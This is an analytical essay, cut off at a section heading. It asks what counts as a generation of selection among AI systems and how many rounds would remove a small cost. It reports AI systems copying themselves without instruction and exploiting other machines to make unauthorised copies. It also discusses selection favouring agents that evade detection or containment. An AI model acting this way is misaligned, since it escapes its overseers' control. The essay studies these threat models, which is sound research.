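# What Counts as a Generation of Selection among AI Systems

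## Selection, generations and the removal of small costs

Natural selection happens whenever the members of a population differ, the differences affect how many successors each member leaves, and successors resemble their predecessors. Biologists developed the theory for organisms. Economists and scholars of culture later borrowed it, and since the early 2000s writers on artificial intelligence have used it to forecast what AI systems will be like after long competition with one another.

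One such forecast is that if AI systems compete, they will lose any goal, scruple or habit that makes a system slightly more expensive to run, because cheaper rivals will replace the systems that have it. But a slight disadvantage removes a trait only over many generations, and AI systems have no births to mark where one generation ends and the next begins. A generation could arguably be a company's new model, a training run (one complete process of fitting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour), a single change to the weights during that run, or a fresh copy started on a server. Published definitions disagree, and the number of generations since 2018 ranges from a handful to many millions depending on the unit used.

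A *round of selection*, or generation, is one cycle in which a person or process compares differing candidates and then copies or builds on some more than others, so that the successors inherit their traits. The *unit of selection* is the thing that varies, is compared and leaves successors, such as a model, a training recipe or a prompt. A *lineage* is a chain of systems in which each inherits weights, data, code or text from the one before.

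### The argument from cost

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any final goal can go with a high level of intelligence. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and the standard example is a highly capable machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim. The weak form is that an agent with such a goal is possible. The strong form adds that the agent need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient", and that the only difficulty it faces is that of making paperclips. The entry's test is to imagine that aliens paid people enormous sums per paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to eat. An agent that wanted paperclips for their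 own sake could answer the same practical questions at least as well.

Both forms concern what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the term to a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and objects to people moving from the possibility claim to the much larger claim that intelligence and motivation will show almost no relation in practice. The cost argument bears on the larger claim, because a possible design can still lose every time it competes with others.

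Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) made an early form of the cost argument, some years before he coined the term. It imagines a population of uploads, human minds running as software, that can multiply as fast as someone can supply hardware. In one scenario, the uploads hand over more and more of their mental functions to standard modules that are more efficient, until the economy is technologically advanced but nobody in it is conscious. In another, the survivors stay conscious but spend their existence on repetitive labour, because any who stop to play or talk fall behind rivals who keep working. Bostrom considered the reply that display can be an advantage, since humour or music may have helped human ancestors win mates and allies, but he doubted that it would remain one once agents had more efficient ways to prove their qualities to one another. As a remedy, he considered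 a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which could change the conditions that determine which types prosper.

The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, uses a version of this argument directly against orthogonality. It concedes that intelligence does not imply human morality and that very strange minds are possible, but denies that a reflective, self-improving system would stay bound to a thin goal it happened to pick up in training. To keep a goal such as making paperclips, the system would have to keep its concept of "paperclip" fixed as its understanding of physics changed, go on treating the goal as final after learning that it arose by accident, and reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. It would also have to hold off competitors that had none of this work to do. The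 essay compares this work to maintaining a translation layer between physical reality and a loose, human-scale idea of bent wire. If competition is hard enough, a system with that layer may lose to one without it. On this view, the goal that survives is the pursuit of intelligence itself.

Arbital's statement of the orthogonality thesis leaves room for this attack because it counts only the difficulty of finding actions that achieve the goal. Any extra difficulty in continuing to pursue the goal, or in building successors that share it, would be evidence against orthogonality. The dispute is then about how large that extra difficulty is, and the 2026 essay gives no figure. Defenders of orthogonality expect it to be tiny, because any competent planner already checks each step against later ones (gather titanium, but in a way that leaves the probe buildable), and checking against one more goal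 at the end of a long chain adds little work. Even if the checking added 5% to the computation, an agent that cares about the goal would have good reason to accept it, since a more efficient design that dropped the goal would be useless to it.

That reply settles whether a capable agent would choose to keep its goal, but not what happens to such agents among rivals that save the 5%. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes the fair point that an agent can have a perfectly workable goal and still lose its place in a population because of it. But the essay's argument about resource use does not reliably lead to the outcome it favours, because intelligence uses compute too. One commenter on the essay pointed to ants, which succeed by fitting their surroundings closely, and suggested that huge numbers of small, quickly changing agents might outcompete very smart ones.

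The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that being able to swap one goal for another takes a great deal of computation, because the agent must keep its goal in a separate slot and plan from scratch at every step. Engineers therefore train the results of planning into a fixed policy and accept the loss of flexibility. This argument gives no reason to think that one goal needs more computation than another once training has built it in. Another essay, *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, describes goals and beliefs evolving together under selection pressure, which would narrow the range of agents that come about, regardless of how much computation each needs to run.

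The 2026 essay presents the singleton as the strongest objection. A system with a foolish goal might need to win only once, after which it could suppress all competitors. The essay answers that holding on to power forever is intellectually demanding, which is plausible but addresses a different question. A ruler without rivals may well waste resources on its goal, but the waste starts no round of selection unless there are less wasteful systems that could leave successors in its place. Bostrom's proposed remedy also depends on the fact that selection requires such competitors.

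Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among companies and armed forces will favour AI agents with weak moral constraints. An agent told to avoid *getting caught* breaking the law has more options than one told to obey it, and will do better whenever the extra options are useful. Biological selection often needs hundreds or thousands of years to change a population visibly. Hendrycks argues that AI systems would need far less time because the change depends on the number of generations, not how long they take. Several AI generations could fit into minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime. Those figures come from a scenario he labels speculative, but elsewhere in the paper he states directly that AI systems will evolve faster because they iterate faster.

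Whether that conclusion follows depends on what happens in each iteration.

### What selection requires

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). Different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations (heritable fitness). A population will change as long as all three principles hold. Most later discussions start from these principles.

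Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so his principles cover cultural transmission as well as genes, and he applied them to molecules, cells and whole populations. The principles also do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in a flask with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Selection among AI systems can therefore occur in a growing market where no product fails, provided that some kinds of system multiply faster than others.

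Hendrycks finds each of the three principles easy to satisfy. Systems vary because different users want different things from them. They differ in fitness because some win more users or imitators than others. Inheritance, which he calls retention, can work by copying and editing an earlier system, by training on data that an earlier system produced, or by imitation. He counts even a model trained from scratch, since its developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. He concludes that evolution by natural selection is assured and that only the intensity of the pressure remains open. But whether selection removes a trait that lowers fitness by a few per cent depends mostly on that intensity, and all three principles can hold while the pressure on the trait is too weak to have much effect for a thousand rounds.

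The standard conditions for natural selection can also hold when the trait doesn't cause the differences in reproduction. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, tested the standard summaries against awkward cases, several of which have close counterparts among AI systems. In the first, disease kills more individuals of one type than of another and nobody reproduces. The mix changes, but Godfrey-Smith is inclined to call this culling, which is one part of the process and not enough by itself. A company that withdraws its most expensive model from sale has culled, but it completes a round of selection only when the remaining models leave successors that resemble them.

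In another case, individuals with a high value of some inert trait Z also have a high value of X, which helps them reproduce. Both traits become more common, but only X has evolved by natural selection, because differences in Z did not cause the differences in reproduction. Biologists call this hitchhiking. A slightly wasteful goal in the most capable model on the market could spread in the same way, because of the model's capability, with the waste making no visible difference. Godfrey-Smith therefore adds the causal condition that variation in a trait must be partly responsible for variation in fitness before the trait's fate can be attributed to selection on it. For the cost argument, this means that seeing lean systems spread is not enough to show that leanness made them spread.

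He counts selection by human choice in the same way as selection by predators or climate, so it is no objection that developers do the choosing. He does not require variation to be random either, although he allows that selection may explain less when something directs the variation. Much of the variation among AI systems is directed, because it comes from engineers who are trying to improve them.

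An equation by the population geneticist George Price separates the two influences. In the form that Godfrey-Smith gives,

change in the mean of Z = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

where Z is a trait, w is relative fitness, Cov(w, Z) is the covariance between them, and the last term is the average difference between parent and offspring, weighted by fitness. The covariance registers selection. The last term registers whatever alters the trait on the way from one generation to the next. If an engineer finds a wasteful habit in a model and trains it out of the successor, the habit goes by way of the last term, and the change would have happened without any competition between wasteful and lean systems.

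### Where a trait's cost comes from

The *per-task cost* of a system is the compute, time or money it uses to complete one task. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The compute needed for a task is roughly the number of tokens the model reads and writes multiplied by the compute per token, and a trait can raise either number.

The most obvious way a trait can make a system use more resources is by lengthening its output. If a model would finish a task in 1,000 tokens and a trait leads it to write 1,020, because it adds caveats or reasons at length about some extra concern, it does about 2% more work in writing. Some training schemes also penalize length directly. Calls to outside tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, use resources and return text that the model must then read. Retries repeat all the work of an attempt. If a system restarts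 a task after each failure and a trait raises the failure rate from 10% to 12%, the average number of attempts rises from 1.11 to 1.14. The task then takes about 2.3% more resources on average, although no single attempt takes more. A trait might also require a larger model, and a model with 2% more weights does about 2% more arithmetic on each token.

Content stored in the weights, such as a peculiar final goal, doesn't change the compute a dense transformer needs to process a given text. In this standard design, every token passes through the whole network, and the computer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight per token, plus some work that grows with the length of the text. The number of operations depends on how many weights there are, not on their values, so a model of 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token whether or not its weights contain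 such a goal. In designs that route each token through only some parts of the network, the compute depends on how many parts a token visits, which designers usually fix beforehand.

This considerably weakens the translation-layer argument for current systems. If a model translates within the fixed computation for each token, the translation takes no extra compute. It takes extra compute when the model has to write out its reasoning, when mistakes force a second attempt, or when developers must enlarge the model to fit everything in. A superfluous goal might also make the model slightly worse at its job by taking up capacity the network could use for something else. That loss would appear as lower quality or retries, and in a large network it may be too small to measure.

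A costly trait is also not always a disadvantage. An AI system's *fitness* is the number of successors it gets, or its share of the next round's compute or use. The *selection coefficient*, s, is the fraction by which a trait lowers fitness in one round. A trait that makes tasks 1% more expensive has s = 1% only if fitness falls in full proportion to cost. If cost has a fifth of the weight in the choice between systems, and quality, reliability and habit make up the rest, the same 1% gives s = 0.2%. If the choice depends only on test scores, s is zero however wasteful the trait is. If the extra tokens produce better answers that buyers prefer, the trait is an advantage.

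### How many rounds a small disadvantage takes

Let p be the share of a large population that has the costly trait. Its odds are p divided by 1 − p, so a share of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. In each round a costly system leaves 1 − s successors for every one that a lean system leaves, and the odds shrink by that factor:

odds after t rounds = starting odds × (1 − s)^t

To fall from 99% of the population to 1%, the costly type must go from odds of 99 to 1 to odds of 1 to 99, a reduction by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The number of rounds is then

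t = ln(9,801) / −ln(1 − s)

At s = 1% this is 9.19 divided by 0.01005, or about 914 rounds. The table gives the result for other values of s, and the share of the population that a costly type would have after ten rounds if it started with half.

| Selection coefficient per round | Rounds to fall from 99% to 1% | Share after 10 rounds, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (a 1% cost with a fifth of the weight) | about 4,600 | 49.5% |
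| 1% | 914 | 47.5% |
| 5% | 179 | 37.5% |
| 10% | 87 | 25.9% |

For small s, the number of rounds multiplied by the selection coefficient has to reach about 9.2. Both the number of generations and the size of the cost are therefore needed to tell whether selection will remove the cost. The starting point has a modest effect. If the lean type begins ten times rarer, the fall takes 229 more rounds at s = 1%.

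Replacement is far quicker in some biological cases because the disadvantage is larger. Lewontin describes evening primrose pollen in which one type fertilises 2.7 times as many ovules as the other. At that ratio, the inferior gene becomes ten times rarer in 2.3 generations. In maize, pollen with the "waxy" gene fertilises only 62% as many ovules as ordinary pollen, so s = 38%, and the formula gives about 19 rounds for the gene to fall from 99% to 1%. With a disadvantage of only a few per cent, replacement has hardly begun after ten or twenty rounds.

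The formula assumes that lean systems have only lean successors. If training keeps producing the costly trait, the trait never disappears. If a fraction u of the successors of lean systems acquire it in every round, selection removes the trait as fast as training restores it when the costly share equals u divided by s. At that share, the change between parent and offspring cancels the covariance in Price's equation. With s = 1% and one in 500 of those successors acquiring the trait, the costly share levels off at 20%. At one in 100, the costly type takes over completely. The cost argument therefore needs a further premise, which its proponents tend to leave unstated, that the process that gave a system its costly goal will not keep giving that goal to lean systems. For goals that arise by accident in training, the opposite seems at least as likely, because developers tend to reuse whatever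 produced the accident.

The same term of the equation can work against the wasteful trait, as when a developer notices the waste and trains it out of every successor in one step. The calculation of how many rounds of selection it takes to remove a trait applies only to traits that nobody is deliberately editing.

### Drift

The table also assumes a population so large that chance effects average out. *Drift* is a change in how common traits are that is due to chance rather than to their effect on fitness. In Godfrey-Smith's example, individuals with a high value of some heritable trait happen to have more offspring, and the trait spreads even though it did not help them reproduce. In a small population, such accidents can easily outweigh a slight advantage.

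An approximation by the geneticist Motoo Kimura shows how much the effect of a small advantage depends on population size. Suppose that a population has N places, that each round fills them by random draws from the offspring of the previous round, and that lean systems have an advantage of s in every draw. If the two types start with half of the places each, the chance that the lean type eventually holds all of them is about 1 / (1 + e^(−Ns)). At s = 1% and N = 1,000, the lean type is practically certain to win. With 100 places its chance is 73%, and with 10 it is 52.5%, which could be distinguished from a coin toss only by observing a great many such populations. Even an advantage of 5% gives the lean type only a 62% chance in a population of 10.

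With ten places and no selection, one of the two types takes over after about 14 rounds on average. In a small population, chance has therefore usually eliminated one type long before the 914 rounds in the table have passed, and selection then has no variation to act on until someone introduces a new type.

N should include only the candidates that leave successors, which may be far fewer than the candidates that exist. If a thousand models are available and developers build on five of them, the N that determines the strength of drift is much closer to five than to a thousand. Even in a very large population, a new type that starts as a single lean system with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of taking over. Otherwise, its line dies out by chance in the early rounds. AI developers can improve these odds by introducing a lean design in many places at once, which a mutation cannot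 do.

### One winner on a noisy score

In many selection processes among AI systems, someone tests a few candidates, builds on the one with the best score and drops the others, rather than letting candidates multiply in proportion to their merit. This can be much faster than the table suggests. If the score were perfectly accurate and took cost into account, and the candidates were equal in everything else, a trait that costs 1% would be gone after one round.

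Scores are not perfectly accurate, however. Suppose one of two otherwise identical candidates is leaner, which makes its true score 1% better, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 3%. The error in the difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of about 4.2% (3% times the square root of two), which is more than four times the true gap. If the errors are normally distributed, the leaner candidate scores higher about 59% of the time. In the other 41% of cases, the tester picks the wasteful candidate and the lean one leaves no successors.

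To choose the leaner candidate 95% of the time when its advantage is 1%, the tester would have to average about 49 independent measurements of each candidate. With an advantage of 5% and the same measurement error, one measurement of each is enough to pick the leaner candidate 88% of the time. In practice, though, candidates seldom differ in only one respect. If they also vary in quality for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 10% on the same scale, the candidate with the 1% advantage wins only about 53% of the time. Removing the measurement error would barely change that figure, since the unrelated differences are real and the tester is right to respond to them. A wasteful trait can therefore survive because the candidate that has it is better in other ways.

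More rounds do not necessarily help, either. Suppose the developers' methods keep producing both lean and costly candidates, so that every round sets one of each against the other. The lean candidate wins 59% of the time in both the first round and the hundredth, because the loser's trait comes back in the next pair. Leanness accumulates only if successors inherit it from the winner and later rounds seldom undo it.

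### Shorter rounds and relabelled time

Hendrycks is right, within limits, that the number of generations matters rather than the number of years. If systems with a 5% disadvantage go through twelve real rounds of selection a year, each with its own comparison and copying, their odds shrink by 46% a year. Their share then falls from 99% to 1% in about 15 years, compared with 179 years at one round a year.

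Calling each month a generation does not make selection remove a wasteful system any sooner. Suppose that buyers compare systems once a year and that a wasteful system loses 5% in each comparison. Spread over twelve monthly generations, that loss is about 0.43% per month, because the twelfth root of 0.95 is 0.9957. The formula then gives 2,150 monthly rounds, which is the same 179 years. Anyone who quotes a selection coefficient therefore has to state the period it covers and count rounds in that same period, rather than apply the yearly 5% to monthly rounds.

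An example in the same paper shows how easily a new version can be mistaken for a generation of selection. Hendrycks describes web browsers as evolving weekly, through patches, with larger changes from year to year. A weekly patch to Chrome replaces one version with the next in a single lineage, so it involves no selection between versions unless several different patches compete and users or engineers keep some of them. The competition between Chrome and Internet Explorer was selection in the full sense, because over a period of years users moved from Internet Explorer to Chrome and Microsoft eventually built its new browser on the technology underlying Chrome.

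Fast copying alone is no better as a measure. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which RNA molecules replicated with the help of an enzyme. In the presence of a chemical that hinders replication, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. At those rates, the mutant would go from 1% of the mixture to 99% in about 52 minutes. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute. Copying was faster, but selection between the two stopped because they multiplied at the same rate.

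Selection can act on the speed of copying itself. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that both split in two, one every day and the other every two days. Each individual has exactly two offspring, so counting offspring per individual shows no difference in fitness, yet the faster type gains on the slower by about 41% a day. Measuring growth per unit of time captures this difference. Among AI systems, a wasteful trait can therefore be a disadvantage even if nobody compares what the systems cost. If the trait makes each cycle of training and testing 2% longer, systems with it complete fewer cycles and fall behind, but only to the extent that each cycle has to wait for the last one to finish.

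## Rival definitions of an AI generation

Researchers who model evolution among AI systems must define a generation, because their equations advance one generation at a time. Their definitions range from a cycle of training and deployment that may last a year to a single act of writing a successor program. The choice affects how fast selection removes a small disadvantage, and under some definitions selection may never remove it.

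### The training and deployment cycle

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, define a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. They define an individual as a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A larger model therefore counts as several individuals, and population size measures the compute in use. Each individual earns revenue and attention, which can support more individuals of the same type in the next cycle. Lo and Zhao call the number it can support in a normal cycle its yield.

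When compute is counted as the individual, using more compute per task lowers a system's fitness only if the money for the extra compute comes out of the budget for successors. A system that needs 5% more compute per task completes about 4.8% fewer tasks on the same hardware. If its income depends on the tasks it completes, and all of that income goes into more systems of the same type, it finances about 4.8% fewer successors. But if customers pay for the extra compute and the supplier buys whatever hardware they need, the system serves the same customers with 5% more compute, which makes its population larger by Lo and Zhao's measure.

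In Lo and Zhao's own example, an aligned system spends a fraction of its yield on a service to humans, while a self-directed one spends everything on its own replication. Suppose that the service takes 5% of the yield, and that humans have stopped controlling deployment and treat both types alike. Over 50 cycles, or 25 years at two cycles a year, the ratio of fully aligned systems to self-directed ones falls to about 0.95^50, or 0.077, of its starting value. Because the 5% is a share of yield, it is already a selection coefficient. A 5% increase in per-task cost would lower the ratio as much only if it reduced the yield by nearly 5%.

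Aligned systems that began with 99% of the population would still have 88% after the 50 cycles, because a drop to a thirteenth would take their odds from 99:1 to about 7.6:1. Going from 99% to 1% would take 179 cycles, or 45 years even at three months each. Only about 9 to 35 cycles, depending on their length, fit between the start of 2018 and late 2026. In that time, a disadvantage of 5% per cycle would have lowered a share of 99% to between 98% and 94%.

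For a favoured type that starts out rare, Lo and Zhao derive a lower bound on the average time it needs to draw level with a rival:

expected cycles ≥ ln(1/z) / (difference in growth rates)

Here z is the favoured type's starting number divided by the rival's, and a growth rate is the expected logarithm of growth per cycle. The bound contains the same kind of logarithm as the rounds formula, but it also holds under random shocks to the population. If the favoured type starts at a hundredth of the rival's number and the rival has a 5% disadvantage, the favoured type takes at least 90 cycles on average to match the rival's number, or between about 22 and 90 years.

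The shocks add noise that does not average out in a large population, because a failure of shared weights or infrastructure hits every member of a lineage at once. Over k cycles, a growth advantage adds up in proportion to k, while the noise grows with the square root of k. If two types differ in growth by 1% per cycle on average, and the difference varies randomly from cycle to cycle with a standard deviation of 20%, the accumulated advantage takes 400 cycles to match the noise. If the average difference is 5%, it takes 16 cycles.

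Lo and Zhao also simulated what happens to alignment once humans stop enforcing it. They started with a population that had gone through 40 cycles of selection with penalties for self-directed behaviour, removed the penalties and tracked the aligned share through 500 random sequences of shocks. After 50 cycles, the average share was still at least 87% in all three cases, although selection would eventually bring it down to 48%, 38% or 20%. The median time to come within five percentage points of the final value ranged from 600 to 2,200 cycles, which is 150 to 550 years even at four cycles a year.

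One of their central results changes with the length of the cycle, as they note in a footnote. In their model, humans may restore aligned systems more readily after a shared failure, which can make up for the yield lost to alignment. When restoration is the only help humans give, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours cannot exceed p/c, where p is the chance of a failure per cycle and c is the fraction of the yield lost to alignment. With p = 2% and c = 10%, the maximum is 20%.

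Suppose those figures describe a three-month cycle and someone redefines the cycle as a year. The chance of at least one failure rises to 7.8%. If alignment still takes a tenth of a system's earnings in each cycle, c stays at 10% and the ceiling rises to 78%. But if systems reinvest their earnings every quarter, the loss compounds to 34% over the year and the ceiling barely changes, at 23%. The right length for a generation therefore depends on how often earnings turn into successors, which people can observe.

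In practice, this link is weak. A company pools the revenue from all its products to fund a new model, and its researchers choose how to build it. The money an efficient system saves may fund an inefficient successor. Lo and Zhao say they leave out selection by the organisations that develop and deploy AI, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts.

*Task Ecologies* (2026) counts whole trained models as individuals instead. This changes both the size of the population and the length of a generation. The hardware that runs one popular model may amount to many thousands of individuals under Lo and Zhao's definition, but it holds only one when whole models are counted. A round of selection may then have only a handful of candidates, which gives drift more influence.

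### Learning and search within a generation

In the companion paper *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask how many generations a population needs to adjust when its environment changes. They compare natural selection alone with two faster processes, which they call Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution. Individuals in the model choose between two actions, and the environment determines which one succeeds in each generation. A lineage grows fastest when the fraction of its members that choose an action equals the probability that the action succeeds. After the change, a small lineage already behaves in the way that is now best, while a large one still has the old behavior.

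Under natural selection alone, neither lineage changes its behaviour, and the population adapts only as the better lineage takes a larger share. If one action's probability of success rises from 50% to 60%, the better lineage gains on the other by about 2% per generation. If it starts with 1% of the population, its rarity adds a delay of roughly 230 generations. If it is absent, the population never adapts, because Lo and Zhao do not include mutation.

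Lamarckian evolution adds inherited learning. In each generation, members of the badly adapted lineage close a fixed fraction of the gap between their behaviour and the best behaviour, and pass the improvement on. If they close 10% of the remaining gap each time, about nine-tenths of the original gap is gone after 22 generations. It no longer causes a long delay if the better lineage starts out rare, because the other lineage improves without being replaced.

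Agent-directed evolution adds a search before the learning step. An agent produces several variants of its behaviour, an evaluator picks the best, and the agent learns from that one. Suppose the agent tries four variants, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a fifth. With the same 10% from learning added, nine-tenths of the gap closes in about eight generations.

Both processes need fewer generations because they change the behaviour itself. Selection can only alter the proportions of existing types, and it works slowly when their fitness is almost equal. In Lo and Zhao's model, learning removes the same fraction of the remaining gap whether the gap reduces a lineage's growth by half or by a thousandth. If developers could train away a tenth of the remaining excess token use each generation, a 5% excess would fall to 0.5% in 22 generations without any selection of lean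 systems over wasteful ones.

This speed depends on what learning and search aim at. Lo and Zhao assume that every step moves towards the best behaviour and that the evaluator recognises it. When they give the evaluator a wrong target, more search takes the system to that target faster. If the tests don't measure resource use, neither learning nor search will remove a wasteful habit. If longer answers score better, both may strengthen it.

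The search step also complicates the count. It compares several candidates and passes on the winner's behaviour, so it is a round of selection within what Lo and Zhao count as one generation. They liken the learning step to training, which moves a system towards what its objective rewards, but whether the updates in a training run are selection or development is a separate question.

### Designing a successor

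*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) defines a generation as one act of designing a successor. It considers AI systems that write the next AI systems while humans decide how much compute each design gets. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI system could design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore replaces the usual model of mutation with a tree of programs that branches forever and never returns to an earlier program.

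His basic equation is short:

y_n(t + 1) = Σ Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

The sum runs over all programs m, where y_m is the abundance of program m, f_m is the compute that humans allocate to its descendants, and Q_nm is the probability that program m designs program n. Humans control f but not Q, which depends on how each program runs.

Average fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. In Harris's simplest example, each program designs exactly one successor. Fitness can fall at every step because humans never have an alternative to choose. The chain can therefore have any number of generations in Harris's sense without any selection.

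Where there are alternatives, a small saving in compute lasts only if designers pass it on to their successors. Suppose wasteful systems get 5% less compute for their descendants than lean ones, and that a lean system designs a lean successor 60% of the time, while a wasteful system does so 50% of the time. The lean share then settles at 55.7%, compared with 55.6% if humans gave both types the same compute. Selection favours the lean type in every round, but each redesign undoes nearly all of the gain. If both types instead design a successor of their own type 99% of the time, the lean share settles at 84%, compared with 50% under equal compute. A few dozen rounds of this second process would reduce the share of wasteful systems more than a million rounds of the first.

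A system at a disadvantage now can also win because it designs better successors. Harris measures long-run success by the *lineage exponent*, which averages the fitness of a program's descendants over many generations. A program that gets 5% less compute than a rival now would be expected to lose if only the present systems were compared, but if its descendants get 2% more in every later generation, its lineage is ahead by the third of those generations.

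Harris proves that fitness converges to the highest reachable value under two further assumptions. The first is that fitness has an upper limit. The second, which he calls η-locking, is that every system has some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which starts a line of descendants just like it. Locking restores faithful inheritance to part of the population, which selection can then build on. But the theorem describes a long-run limit, so it does not show that a 1% saving will prevail within any particular number of generations.

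In Harris's account, efficiency matters only as far as humans consider it when they allocate compute. His examples are allocating compute by performance on set tasks and by human judgment, and either method could ignore a difference of a few per cent. He does include one automatic penalty, which is that a program leaves no successor if it fails to finish its design within a time limit. A program that runs 2% slower but still meets the limit incurs no such penalty.

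### Breeders and ecosystems

Harris leaves the allocation of compute to humans, and a 2026 dispute in the journal PNAS was about how long that will remain realistic. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, describes systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves evolve. In its "breeder" scenarios, humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, while in its "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment without anyone imposing it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, writing with Simon Friederich, had already drawn a similar distinction between domesticated AI and AI that has "gone feral".

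*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, by Boudry, recounts the argument of Müller and his co-authors that breeding offers less safety than the comparison with farm animals suggests. Breeders selected animals and crops for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which did not affect human control. Developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which narrows the cognitive gap on which human control depends. Control over reproduction is also dispersed, because anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights. Users, hobbyists and competitors therefore all influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility while downstream platforms select for engagement and attackers select for offensive skill. Any imperfect attempt at containment also favours the systems best at evading it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

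They also expect evolution of this kind to be fast. Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explained that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, since a language model might work out which function it needs and then find code that provides it. Like Lo and Zhao's faster processes, this would allow a large change to happen in fewer rounds.

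Boudry accepts that uncontrolled Darwinian evolution would be dangerous, but he denies that current AI is close to it. One of his examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code and a program keeps a growing archive of the results. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring. He also argues that selection by many people with different preferences is still breeding, since countless farmers and dog owners produced many types of crops and dogs without any central plan. An AI system that a criminal selects for fraud may do harm, but the criminal's purposes explain its traits. Developers retrain models that appear to deceive people, so deceptiveness seems to lower fitness at present.

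He condensed this essay into a commentary for PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They acknowledge that this behaviour is not yet a result of evolution, but think it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. They call for immediate regulation because of the possible damage.

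Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders judged dogs by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He also quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that in machine learning "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems that have to survive. If Drexler is right, the systems people use are mostly not the units of selection, so counting them does not give the number of candidates for selection.

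Boudry gives two very different estimates of the number of generations and derives neither. In the first essay, he writes that a drive for dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection unless someone programmed it in. In the later one, he writes that evolution in the wild would need millions of rounds to produce independent drives. An existing trait with a 1% advantage takes about a thousand rounds to spread, so the larger figure makes sense only if such drives require a long series of separate changes that spread one after another.

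When a system uses slightly more resources per task, what selection responds to matters more than whether humans do the selecting. Boudry describes Tierra, a digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. If a program needs 2% more processor time for each copy, it makes about 2% fewer copies, even if nobody notices the waste. A human breeder may ignore resource use entirely or discard a wasteful design in one round. The argument about resource use is strongest in an ecosystem, where resource use directly affects reproduction. Both sides of the dispute regard such an ecosystem as a future danger rather than the present state of AI.

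### Four tests

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but think regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it. Four questions are enough to find out whether an AI process contains rounds of selection that could remove a small disadvantage.

1. *Do the candidates differ?* They have to differ in the trait in question while they are in competition. A thousand copies of a model with the same weights offer no choice between sets of weights.
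2. *Does anything compare them with each other?* A person may rank them, a program may score them, or they may simply multiply at different rates in the same environment. A safety check that every candidate can pass is not a comparison, because passing it takes nothing away from the others.
3. *Do successors inherit the difference?* They may do so through weights, data, code or text, but a slight tendency to pass the difference on is not enough to preserve a small saving.
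4. *Does cost affect the comparison?* Godfrey-Smith's causal condition has to hold for cost itself, and not only for traits that happen to accompany it.

A process that fails any of the first three tests contains no rounds of selection on the trait, however many copies or versions it produces. One that fails only the fourth contains rounds of selection, but they put no pressure on cost. Rounds also have to follow one another within a lineage. If ten companies each complete four cycles in a year, their models have gone through four generations, not forty.

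The answers can change with the unit even within a single project. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. As Lo and Zhao describe the project, about 10,000 agents worked at the same time for some 88 hours, tried different approaches, shared what they found and built on the promising results. If all the agents ran on the same weights, there was no selection between weights. But the approaches differed, and the agents compared them and carried findings from one attempt into the next, so approaches pass the first three tests. In this account, agents favoured an approach because it was promising, and they would hardly have dropped a promising one for taking 2% more compute. The number of rounds depends on how many times in succession the agents dropped some approaches and built on others,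 which cannot be worked out from the number of agents or the hours they worked.

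## An experiment in which language models reproduce and compute is scarce

A laboratory experiment, unlike a project such as OpenAI's, can fix the number of rounds in advance. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes very small language models that produce their own successors. Every generation has a clear beginning and end, and Hintze chose for each experiment whether the compute a model used would affect its chance of leaving successors.

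### How the models reproduce

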